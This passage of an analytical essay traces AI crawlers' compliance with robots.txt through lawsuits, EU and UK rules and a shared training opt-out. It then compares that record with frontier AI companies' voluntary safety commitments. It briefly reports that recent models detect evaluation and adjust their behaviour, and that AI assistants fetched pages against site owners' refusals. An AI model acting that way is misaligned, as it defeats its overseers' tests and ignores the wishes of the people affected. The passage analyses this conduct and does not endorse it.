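Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations about industry practice and about changes OpenAI had made to GPTBot's handling of robots.txt, but Stein (2025) refused permission in a second *Opinion & Order*. *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that other plaintiffs are making the same argument in several cases. Sookman, in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, calls the decision the first of its kind in AI copyright litigation. Other judges don't have to follow it, but any who disagree would have to explain how robots.txt controls access when, under the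 standard that defines it, it does not authorise access.

At this stage, a court has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision does not establish that GPTBot ignored robots.txt. GPTBot obeyed robots.txt on the San Diego and Chicago test sites.

OpenAI still has to defend the rest of the case, including the main copyright claims, which its motion did not challenge. In June 2026 it was arguing that a recent Supreme Court decision, *Cox v. Sony*, ruled out the claim that it had contributed to infringement by others, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. Ignoring robots.txt is not an offence in itself, but it could still matter if a publisher wins on copyright. Evidence that a company ignored an explicit refusal might help to show that it infringed wilfully, which raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work.

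Reddit's users own most of what they post, so the company can't easily sue for copyright infringement. In June 2025 it instead sued Anthropic for breach of its user agreement, among other things. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputes the claims. If Reddit is right, Anthropic broke a public promise about crawling, and no one could have learned that from its clean record on two academic test sites.

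A website that sues for breach of contract has to show that the crawler's operator accepted its terms. Federal copyright law can also override contract and other state-law claims that amount to a complaint about copying. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim for that reason. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's case against the scraping company Bright Data on partly similar grounds.

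In October 2025 Reddit filed a second suit, against Perplexity and three companies that collect web data. Reddit alleges that the data companies evaded Google's defences against automated searches to take Reddit posts from Google's results, and that Perplexity bought data from at least one of them. This circumvention claim starts out stronger than Ziff Davis's because Google's defences actually block visitors.

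| Case | What the defendant allegedly ignored or evaded | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ziff Davis v. OpenAI | Robots.txt | Circumvention claim dismissed in December 2025; copyright claims continuing in June 2026 |
| Reddit v. Anthropic | Reddit's user agreement and robots.txt | Filed in June 2025; no ruling on the merits by the end of that year |
| Reddit v. SerpApi, Perplexity and others | Google's defences against automated searches | Filed in October 2025; no ruling on the merits by the end of that year |

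Stein's reasoning also gives owners a legal reason to use real blocks, because getting past a password or similar barrier is much closer to what the DMCA forbids than ignoring robots.txt is.

### Europe's opt-out

European law gives an owner's refusal legal effect. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for automated analysis, even for profit, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. For works on the public web, Article 4(3) gives "machine-readable means" as an example of an appropriate way to reserve the use. A company that copies a reserved work without a licence or another copyright exception risks an infringement claim.

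The directive does not say what counts as machine-readable. The question came up when a German photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 while building a public dataset for AI training. The photo agency's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated copying. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under a separate exception for scientific research, which has no opt-out. The court suggested in passing that ordinary language might be machine-readable, since AI can understand it.

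The appeal court also ruled for LAION, in December 2025, but was stricter about the opt-out. It held that the agency's wording was not machine-readable with the technology available in 2021. This reasoning favours owners who use a format that crawlers already read, such as robots.txt. It also means that wording that fails as an opt-out one year could become valid a few years later, as software improves. The court allowed a further appeal.

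The EU's AI Act builds on this rule by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting Article 4(3) reservations. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, as specified in RFC 9309, when they collect training data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

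Companies that decline to sign the Code must still obey the law behind it. The Act provides for fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose them on developers of general-purpose models. That makes the Code's promise to follow robots.txt harder to abandon than OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI could withdraw by editing a web page.

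It is harder to show that the Code changed anything. The training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic obeyed robots.txt in tests that ended in March 2025, before the Code existed, so their obedience afterwards is weak evidence that the Code had an effect. In addition, the chapter is about crawling for training, whereas most of the trouble in 2025 and 2026 came from programs that fetch pages for users. Better evidence would be a company that had ignored robots.txt when collecting training data and stopped after signing.

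### The case against making robots.txt law

Some people who want an open web think Europe is going the wrong way. Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive, argued on an IETF mailing list in July 2025 that adding AI rules to the standard would turn robots.txt into "a tool for monetizing the internet" and invite governments to write it into law (Kahle 2025, *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*).

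Kahle mainly argues that robots.txt often doesn't reflect what the owner wants. A technician adds a rule to deal with a temporary problem, and nobody removes it. He recalls a deputy librarian of Congress who could not get such a rule taken off a collection of public-domain material on the Library's own website, although the rule was not Library policy. On sites such as Facebook, the platform, rather than the people who wrote the posts, controls the file. If robots.txt were legally binding, everyone would have to follow these accidental rules.

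Kahle has an interest here because the Archive runs crawlers and has stopped following robots.txt on some sites. But independent evidence supports him. Lawenda found that one hosting company's default setting produced most of the Czech training opt-outs. Article 4(3) requires the rightholder to make the reservation, so a court could reasonably ask whether a shop owner who never saw that setting had reserved anything.

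His remedy is less convincing. He wants the standard to leave AI out, so that people can keep using robots.txt for AI voluntarily, as they already do. Under this voluntary system, OpenAI dropped its promise about ChatGPT-User and Ziff Davis found that the DMCA could not help. A law could avoid the problems in many of his examples by covering only rules that mention AI and by exempting libraries and archives. It would still have to deal with platforms and hosting companies that set those rules for other people.

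Britain's regulator avoided most of these problems by leaving robots.txt alone. It ordered one company to build its own control and placed no duty on libraries, researchers or small search engines.

### How Google came to offer a choice

Google launched AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in the United States in May 2024. According to PPC Land (2026), for a long time publishers could keep their pages out of Google's AI search features only by giving up visibility in ordinary search. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) then became involved.

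| Date | The CMA | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 October 2025 | Designates Google as having "strategic market status" in search | |
| 28 January 2026 | Proposes a requirement on publishers' content | Says it is "exploring" an opt-out |
| February 2026 | | A senior executive calls it a "huge engineering project" |
| 18 March 2026 | | Says it is developing the opt-out |
| 3 June 2026 | Imposes the requirement | Starts testing the opt-out with some British sites |
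| 1 September 2026 | | Has released the opt-out worldwide |
| 1 December 2026 | | Has added data on clicks from AI features |
| 3 December 2026 | Main duties take effect | |
| 3 March 2027 | Duty to offer page-level control takes effect | |

Strategic market status is a legal category for companies with entrenched power in a digital market. It lets the CMA set binding rules for Google's search business and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

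Google took its first public step on the day the consultation opened. *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* mentions the consultation in its second sentence, then says Google is exploring a specific opt-out. The test version followed 18 weeks later. *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* presents it as a response to publisher feedback and discussions with regulators. Publishers had been complaining for well over a year without getting an opt-out, so the regulator probably made the difference. The European Commission opened its own investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in December 2025, which may have added to the pressure.

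Google also changed its position on page-level controls. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) records that Google opposed letting publishers withhold individual pages, arguing that this would require constant recrawling, cost both sides money and confuse users. The CMA found no evidence that extra crawling would be necessary and noted that Google offered page-level settings for other purposes. Google later told the CMA that page-level controls were feasible if it had nine months to build them.

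The same thing happened with fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job. Google argued that a wider control could damage its ability to innovate, then said it didn't expect to need an additional control to comply. Part of the explanation may be that the CMA kept the duty manageable, for example by not requiring Google to remove text already in its models. Even so, a company's estimate of a rule's burden deserves less trust while the company is still trying to avoid the rule, and this applies equally to an AI developer explaining why a safety measure is impractical.

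The CMA rejected a stronger remedy, backed by Cloudflare and several publishers, that would have made Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. Publishers could then have blocked one crawler and allowed the other, and checked their own logs to see whether Google complied. The CMA concluded that running two crawlers across the whole web would cost much more than better controls. Publishers still can't check for themselves whether Google keeps a withheld page out of its AI. They rely on the CMA, which can demand evidence from Google and will receive regular compliance reports, the first by 3 January 2027.

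*Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 1 September that Google had released the opt-out worldwide, although British law covers only what Google shows to people in the United Kingdom. Google may have done this out of goodwill, but it may also be cheaper to run one system everywhere than a separate one for Britain, and the worldwide release could help Google with regulators elsewhere. The CMA also required Google to provide click figures. Google's initial reports left them out, but *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google had added them by 1 December, two days before the duty took effect.

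It isn't yet clear how much publishers gain from being able to opt out. The CMA forbids Google from lowering a site in its ordinary results for opting out, and Google promises not to. But a site that opts out gets no visitors from AI Overviews, which has more than 2.5 billion monthly users, and the summary still appears above the ordinary results, with content from other sites. Some publishers told the CMA that they might feel unable to opt out for this reason.

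The CMA's rule stops Google from undermining an opt-out by, for instance, paying another company to crawl the site, but it allows Google to use open datasets that contain the withheld pages. Publishers asked the CMA to close this gap, and it declined on the grounds that such datasets are available to everyone.

Publishers also wanted the CMA to move faster on fair payment. The CMA has held off so far. It says the opt-out should strengthen publishers' position in negotiations, and that it will bring forward further measures if they still don't get a fair exchange.

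## How rival companies agreed on one AI training opt-out

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all said they would recognise the same AI training opt-out, using a specification written by an engineer at Anthropic. All four companies already offered some way to refuse training. Britain ordered Google to give publishers a choice, but no regulator ordered the rival companies to recognise the same opt-out. The agreement doesn't cover assistants looking up pages to answer questions, which Cloudflare and some publishers had come to see as a bigger threat than training.

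### Why the standards group was late

The IETF chartered its AI Preferences working group on 7 January 2025 and gave it until the end of August to finish, according to the group's history in *AI Preferences (aipref)*. The group had to define a vocabulary of uses that a site owner could allow or refuse, and a way to attach those preferences to content, for example in robots.txt. The charter on the IETF's website excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training, so even a finished standard would have left companies to decide whether to comply.

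In September 2025 the group asked for final comments on its drafts, and several participants objected to the basic design. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains the main objection, that AI is a technique rather than a purpose. Telling a company not to use AI on a page is a bit like telling it not to use the Python programming language. Search engines use AI throughout their systems, so a site that refused all AI might also be refusing to appear in search results. That month the IETF moved the deadlines to August 2026.

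Slides from the IETF's October 2025 meeting in Zürich suggested that members could probably agree on a training preference, but showed little consensus on how models may use pages after training. Progress was slow after that. In March 2026, the group's co-chair, Mark Nottingham, said that it got work done at its special meetings but little between them, according to IETF minutes (2026).

Even training was hard to define. Spam filters also learn from text, and few publishers would mind helping to train one. In April 2026 members considered a narrow definition that covered only models able to generate content or designed to do so. Some feared a "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model for another purpose and later uses it to generate text. Those present strongly preferred a broader definition, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026).

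By September the draft had gone back to generative models. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) excludes the training of models used only for non-generative tasks, even if those models could generate text. If a company later used such a model to generate text, it would violate the page owner's preference only after the model had already been trained on the page.

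Live retrieval was even harder to agree on. At the April meeting, some participants said that AI systems looking up pages were replacing search traffic and could damage a publisher's reputation by garbling its content, for instance by merging several recipes into one. Another participant objected that controlling how people use published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. Keller and Thomson's draft has a category for using a page as input to a generative model, but it excludes pages that the user provides directly. The group had not decided whether pasting a link counts as providing the page. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree on much the same question about fetching pages for users.

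Members also argued about whether a website's terms of use should override its machine-readable preferences, a question engineers can't settle for every country's courts. After the August 2026 deadline passed, Keller and Thomson's September draft still carried a warning that it did not reflect the group's consensus.

### One more group in robots.txt

Kevin Kelley, who works on technical standards at Anthropic, sent the group's mailing list a draft of his own on 30 October. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI published their announcements the same day, as Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports. Kelley's draft gives this example:

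```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The name in the first line stands for a use of the pages, not a crawler, and any company that supports the draft looks for the group under that name. Kelley could have invented a new kind of line instead, but Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software ignores lines in robots.txt that it doesn't recognise.

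The usual matching rules apply. The address /news/budget.html matches only the disallow rule, so the owner prefers that nobody train generative AI on that page. The address /press-kit/logo.html matches both rules, but the allow rule is longer, so the owner is happy for companies to train on it. Neither rule affects crawling, so GPTBot may fetch both pages unless the owner also writes an ordinary rule against it.

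Under Kelley's draft, a file with no `__usage_ai-training` group expresses no preference about training, even if its general `*` group closes the whole site to every robot. This avoids reading an opinion about AI into old rules against robots in general, but sites that block every robot they don't name will have to add a group to use the new signal.

The table summarises what each company has announced, as Rijo and Sasson report it. Anthropic's row is based on Kelley's message to the mailing list, because Anthropic had not made its own announcement by 30 October.

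| Company | Start | What the opt-out covers | Existing controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training, with a separate setting for use in AI answers | Retires two older tags |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training future Gemini models, and use in answers from Gemini Apps and Vertex AI | Google-Extended stays and takes precedence |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Generative AI training | Current robots.txt policy stays |
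| Anthropic | No date, but work has begun | Generative AI training, under Kelley's draft | No change announced |

The same three lines will therefore have different effects at different companies. Google plans to treat the shared opt-out as a rule against Google-Extended, which controls both training and grounding. Grounding means giving a model web pages to draw on as it answers. Sasson found no way described in Google's documentation to refuse training but keep grounding. A newspaper that wants readers to find it through the Gemini app may then decide not to opt out, even though opting out would not affect its place in Google's ordinary search results.

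Microsoft lets site owners decide on training and grounding separately. Owners can also allow grounding in Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, and refuse it in the services Microsoft sells to other businesses.

### When Microsoft drops its old tags

Since 2023 Microsoft has let website owners limit AI use of their pages with two existing tags, NoCache and NoArchive. Reports differ on when it will stop honouring them. The date is 1 February 2027 according to Abu-Fadel's *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (2026), but 1 March according to Sasson.

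Schwartz (2026) reports in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* that Microsoft starts honouring the new preferences on 1 February, and that owners who rely on the old tags have until 1 March to replace them. But if Microsoft detects either new preference anywhere on a site before then, it ignores the old tags on all of that site's pages. An owner who converts ten pages of a large site in February could therefore lose the protection on the rest.

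Microsoft is offering a temporary grounding setting from 15 December 2026 until 30 September 2027. But a site owner who refused AI use in 2023 and doesn't hear about the change will lose that refusal by March. Microsoft did announce the change in advance, which OpenAI apparently didn't do when it edited its promise about ChatGPT-User.

### What critics object to

The companies jointly endorsed the draft before the IETF had finished reviewing it. Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, called this "the antithesis" of the standards process. Kelley had submitted the draft as an individual, and the working group had not adopted it. The joint announcement made it harder for the group to choose something else, because site owners will start using the new lines and nobody will want to break their files.

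On the other hand, the group had missed two deadlines, and robots.txt was in use for 28 years before it became a standard. In *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, Schwartz (2026) reports that Google's John Mueller argued that the signal lets site owners benefit from the training definition now, while the group keeps working on the rest of its vocabulary. Owners who want to refuse training do gain something by not waiting for an agreement about search summaries.

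Springer also objects that companies may train on a page unless its owner opts out. This default matters a great deal because most owners do nothing. An owner who writes nothing has expressed no preference, and Keller and Thomson leave each company to decide what to do in that case. The companies treat silence as permission. Microsoft, for example, told owners in Bing's *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content* that it might train on pages carrying neither tag. European copyright law has the same default, so Springer's complaint is partly about the law.

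Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which manages advertising for independent publishers, called the signal "window dressing". He pointed out that the companies haven't promised to stop buying text from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl. The signal doesn't cover live retrieval either, although some publishers' licensing deals do. Bannister still thought it was worth having as one more tool.

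Meta has not committed to the signal. Its spokesperson Andy Stone wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences about their content, but Meta could hold that position and still ignore this signal.

The companies argue for the signal mostly on grounds of convenience. OpenAI noted that owners previously had to find each provider's crawlers and write separate rules for each. A single name could also cover a company that starts training models next year, but only if that company chooses to check for it.

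### Moving together, or moving under pressure

The companies may have agreed because restraint is easier when rivals accept it too. A company that gives up training text puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that keep using it, but the disadvantage is much smaller if they give up the same text. Google told Schwartz that it was acting "alongside peer AI providers as part of a shared commitment", and four companies are very unlikely to have chosen the same unusual name on the same day without coordinating.

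The shared signal could make some of the companies lose access to a fair amount of text. If every owner who had barred OpenAI from C4's largest sources by April 2024 had used a shared opt-out instead, the share of text in those sources closed to Anthropic would have risen from 13.3% to at least 25.9%. Anthropic would have lost more than OpenAI, yet an Anthropic engineer wrote the draft. That fits the idea that companies will accept a restriction when it also applies to their rivals.

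But the agreement could restore little restraint, because GPTBot and ClaudeBot had already obeyed robots.txt in the academic tests. Compliance had failed mainly when assistants fetched pages for users, and the companies reached no agreement about those fetches. OpenAI did not restore its old promise about ChatGPT-User.

The other explanation is that the companies chose a mild standard because legal pressure was growing. Google named regulators among those who had asked for an easier opt-out, and described the proposal as consistent with the EU's Code of Practice. All four companies had already agreed to follow robots.txt in training crawls when they signed the Code, so following one more group of rules in the same file was a small change. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, hasn't committed to the signal either. This pattern suggests that legal pressure mattered, but Meta may simply dislike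 commitments of this kind.

Legal pressure only loosely explains the timing. Britain's requirement and the EU's power to fine developers both date from the summer of 2026, but the British rule covers only Google's search. By April 2025, before the EU published its Code, Microsoft's Krishna Madhavan had already co-written a proposal to put AI preferences into robots.txt (Canel and Madhavan (2025), *Robots Exclusion Protocol Extension to communicate AI preferences vocabulary*). The EU had passed the law behind the Code by then, so this doesn't rule out a legal motive. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to act. Six weeks before the October announcement, Cloudflare had made obeying a no-training rule one of its conditions for letting mixed-purpose crawlers into sites that refuse training.

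Legal pressure probably better explains what the companies agreed to, since European law already backs page owners who refuse AI training. Coordination better explains why they settled on one signal instead of adding four more of their own. Microsoft's grounding control doesn't fit either explanation neatly. It goes beyond the joint signal, but it also replaces a choice Microsoft had offered since 2023.

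### What to look for in 2027

Server logs, which supplied most of the evidence about robots.txt, will be nearly useless for checking this promise, because they record crawling and the promise is about training. Researchers can easily count how many sites add the new group, but that count will reflect what owners want and won't show whether companies comply.

Researchers could run a better test by planting invented facts on the web. After a company has begun to honour the signal, they would publish 2,000 pages, each with one made-up fact. They would disallow training on a random half of the pages and allow it on the rest. They could do this on a single website, because the signal can be set separately for each path. Some months later, they would ask the company's new models about the facts, with web search switched off.

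| Facts the model knows from pages that allow training | Facts it knows from pages that refuse | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 | The company mostly honours the signal |
| 60 of 1,000 | 57 of 1,000 | The signal makes little or no difference |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | The test reveals nothing, because no page left a trace |

The second result would not prove that the company's own crawler had supplied the text, which might have come from Common Crawl or a reseller. The source would hardly matter to the owner. Researchers could also publish a similar set of pages before the company's start date, to see whether its behaviour changed when the promise took effect. Microsoft says it will apply the new preferences as it crawls, so pages it collected before February may be no use for testing whether it keeps its promise.

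Passing such a test would not show why a company complied. Its response to opt-outs from live retrieval would be more informative, because honoring them could make its assistant noticeably worse. If Google and OpenAI agreed to a shared retrieval opt-out in countries where no regulator was demanding one, that would be much stronger evidence that rivals can restrain themselves by acting together.

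## Where the comparison with safety commitments holds and where it fails

With both robots.txt and safety commitments, the company that bears the burden of keeping the promise also decides whether to keep it, and this similarity matters most for prediction. Most of the differences make safety commitments look weaker. The company writes the rule itself, holds nearly all the evidence of whether it complied, and may have far more to give up by complying. The people at risk also can't block a training run, whereas a website can try to block a crawler. Two differences make safety commitments look stronger: only a few well-known companies train frontier models, the most capable ones, and those companies would suffer in a disaster too.

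A safety framework most closely resembles the documentation in which a company tells site owners which of its crawlers obey robots.txt. The company writes that documentation and can change it whenever it likes, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT-User. The robots.txt file itself is a worse match because it is written by the site owner, whose interests oppose the company's.

| Feature | Robots.txt | Safety commitments | What the difference suggests for safety |
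| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the rule | The site owner | The company | Easier rules, so fewer open breaches |
| Who can rewrite it | The owner; the company can change only its promise to obey | The company | More rewriting |
| What obeying costs | Some pages, often replaceable | Anything from a report to a delayed model | Less compliance with the strictest promises |
| Who can observe a breach | The site owner, in server logs | Mostly the company's staff | More hidden breaches |
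| How many must comply | Well over a hundred crawlers | About a dozen companies | Easier agreement, but one defector can do more harm |
| Who suffers | The site owner | The public, including the company | More restraint |
| Whether they can defend themselves | Yes, by blocking | Hardly, except through governments | Less compliance |
| Whether anyone can undo the harm | Partly, through payment | Not after a catastrophe | Fewer chances to learn from a breach |

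### Who writes the rule and who sees the breach

A company that has never broken its safety framework may have kept a demanding commitment or set itself an easy one. Crawler records are easier to interpret because crawler operators do not choose which pages are off limits.

Companies differ in how openly they rewrite their promises. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. This is more open than OpenAI was with its crawler documentation, but no regulator or other outside body has to agree to Anthropic's changes.

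Outsiders can check whether a crawler obeys robots.txt much more easily than whether a company keeps a safety promise. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR received a private version of Anthropic's report and a lot of other unpublished data. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from the review, though METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders without that access would have had much less evidence.

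Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only when a report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed that threshold, although the Trust can request a review at any time. Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that the company will effectively be "grading its own homework".

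Employees can partly make up for the missing server logs. Anthropic promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 of its employees and to let staff report breaches anonymously. But unlike a site owner who reads a log, an employee who speaks up may be risking their career.

A company can also break a safety promise without knowing it, and the history of crawlers doesn't help predict that kind of failure. An engineer can read a crawler's code to see whether it checks robots.txt, but a developer can be sincerely wrong about what its model can do. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and argues that full access to the model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this.

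### What a company gives up and what it risks

A crawler that skips a closed page loses only that page, and similar text is often available elsewhere. Safety promises vary much more in what a company must give up to keep them. Publishing a report takes staff time. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, sees no plausible way to protect the company's models against state-backed attackers within about two years except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

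On the other hand, a developer has a reason for restraint that a crawler's operator lacks. In the simple model of robots.txt, a company weighs *V*, the gain from disobeying, against *p* × *L*, the expected cost of getting caught. For safety, the company should also count the damage that a disaster would do to it:

*V* < *p* × *L* + *r* × *D*

Here *r* is how much the breach raises the chance of a disaster, and *D* is what the company itself would lose in one. For a crawler, *r* × *D* is practically zero. Suppose *V* is 25, *p* is 0.1, *L* is 50 and *D* is 10,000. The company breaks even when *r* is (25 − 5) ÷ 10,000, or 0.002. If it believes the breach adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, the right-hand side is 35 and it keeps the promise. If it believes the breach adds 0.1 points, the right-hand side is 15 and it breaks the promise.

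These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much can depend on the company's estimate of *r*. Nobody can measure *r*, and the company has an interest in putting it low. A company that expects a rival to build the same dangerous model anyway will put *r* near zero. Anthropic makes the related argument in its policy that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". So a company's fear of disaster restrains it most reliably when it expects its rivals to hold back too. *D* is also limited to what the company and its owners can lose, while the public could lose far more.

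The public can do little to protect itself directly. A site owner can enforce robots.txt with a blocking tool such as Cloudflare's Robotcop, but nobody outside an AI company can block a training run. People can stop buying the product, sue after an injury or ask a government to act, but all three may come too late.

Years of small robots.txt violations gave publishers time to collect evidence, go to court and install better defences. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), gives a harsher example of learning from failure. A dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to pass such a law. Most broken safety promises would not have that result, and a company that misses a reporting deadline can still publish the report late. Some breaches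 matter far more because their harm would be irreversible, but we can't infer from this how likely they are.

### Few companies, but one may be enough

The dozen or so companies with safety frameworks are easier to monitor than the 130 named bots that Kim and colleagues logged. They are also easier to bring to an agreement. Four of them, for example, accepted a shared training opt-out.

A site owner gets most of the benefit of robots.txt if eleven crawlers out of twelve obey it. The public may get much less from eleven careful developers if the twelfth releases a model that helps people make biological weapons. If each of twelve companies had a 95% chance of keeping a promise, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve kept it would be 54% (0.95^12). If only four of them could build a model that dangerous, the chance that all four kept it would be 81%.

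Because there are few companies, it is also practical for one to promise restraint if others show it or if no rival is close. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. But it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether such conditions hold. Companies also find it hard to see what is happening inside their rivals.

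Wildeford describes competition over safety as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each gains by being less careful. An agreement would help a great deal in that situation if companies could check that the others were keeping it. Karnofsky doesn't think the description fits, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If those companies would race even when everyone else had agreed to stop, a voluntary agreement would not be enough.

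### Three positions on what robots.txt can teach

Some critics think voluntary restraint lasts only while it is convenient. Belshaw draws this lesson from robots.txt in *Is CC Signals the new robots.txt?*, arguing that respect for voluntary signals "only lasts as long as it suits the interests" of the scrapers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* (2024) covered the Seoul agreement under the headline "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient", and its *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) cited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as a demonstration of the danger of relying on voluntary governance.

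The best argument for this position is that even executives who believe in a promise may decide that they can't keep it alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Even Karnofsky, who has spent years promoting safety frameworks, doesn't believe that any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of one. He expects companies that made such promises only for appearances to abandon them once the promises restrict what they can do.

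The position that companies restrain themselves only when it is convenient risks becoming true by definition, because one can find some benefit in almost any act of restraint afterwards. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, so although the delay looks costly, a critic could say that it was convenient after all. A fair test has to estimate the cost of restraint before the company decides.

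Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that public promises bind identifiable companies better than critics think. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this could work. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Wildeford adds that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a common voluntary practice can become a standard that companies can be sued for failing to meet.

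Karnofsky offers the most direct evidence that a promise changed what a company did, which the crawler studies could not provide. Anthropic had publicly committed to making its models hard to jailbreak (trick into giving help they should refuse). Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like its policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. Later, when employees wanted to change a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update of a safeguards report. However, Karnofsky helped design the policy, and we cannot observe what Anthropic would have done without it.

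Critics answer that a promise is worth little if the company can rewrite it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another says that people relied on the policy when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic's reputation did suffer, then, but the prospect of that damage didn't stop the company from rewriting the policy.

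*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* defends such policies on the narrower grounds that voluntary action, though not enough, makes effective regulation easier to write. A company's promise could then be useful even if the company would not have kept it for long.

A sceptic could also reject the whole comparison because the cases differ too much. Hardly anyone has argued this at length, probably because few people have made the comparison. Kahle remembers robots.txt as a way to stop robots from accidentally changing mailing lists or moving website cameras pointed at coffee pots. The sceptic could argue that this is very different from deciding whether to delay a model worth billions of dollars. Rost cautions that a sample of six governance arrangements could not show whether governance failed because the AI was too capable or because the institutions were weak. That caution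 applies even more strongly to robots.txt, which is a single case.

This objection rules out carrying over any percentages, such as using ChatGPT-User's record on closed pages to estimate how often a developer will skip a safety test. It is weaker against conclusions about what makes a company more or less likely to keep a promise. In both cases, a company has more reason to drop a promise when keeping it is more burdensome and when outsiders are less likely to notice. Most of the differences between the cases change how burdensome the promise is or how likely outsiders are to notice. The comparison fails when a model hides its abilities from its own developer, because the company then can't choose whether to comply.

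Critics and defenders of voluntary promises can both expect companies to keep promises that impose little burden. Both have reason to worry about burdensome promises that outsiders can't check, since companies won't be embarrassed by breaking a promise if nobody finds out. They disagree most about burdensome promises that are easy to check, so those cases would do most to settle the argument.

### Five predictions and what would refute them

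The predictions below are inferences from the crawler evidence, and no published study has tested them as a set. They were made in December 2026, after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February, so that case can illustrate a prediction but only weakly confirm it. Williams and Freund point out that many of the dozen or so companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so the companies are not independent tests of the predictions.

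| Prediction | What would refute it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Named companies mostly keep promises that outsiders can check | They break at least half of these promises, or auditors find that they keep equally costly hidden promises just as often |
| 2. Compliance falls as a promise demands more | Companies keep promises that independent judges rated as costly in advance about as often as cheap ones |
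| 3. Promises erode through rewriting and narrowed scope more than through open breach | Open breaches of promises still in force outnumber revisions that weaken a promise |
| 4. Companies that never promised behave worst | Companies with similar models but no commitments do as well on the same outside tests |
| 5. Restraint lasts where an outsider can impose a cost | Companies drop punishable promises as readily as others, or keep costly ones for years when nobody can punish them |

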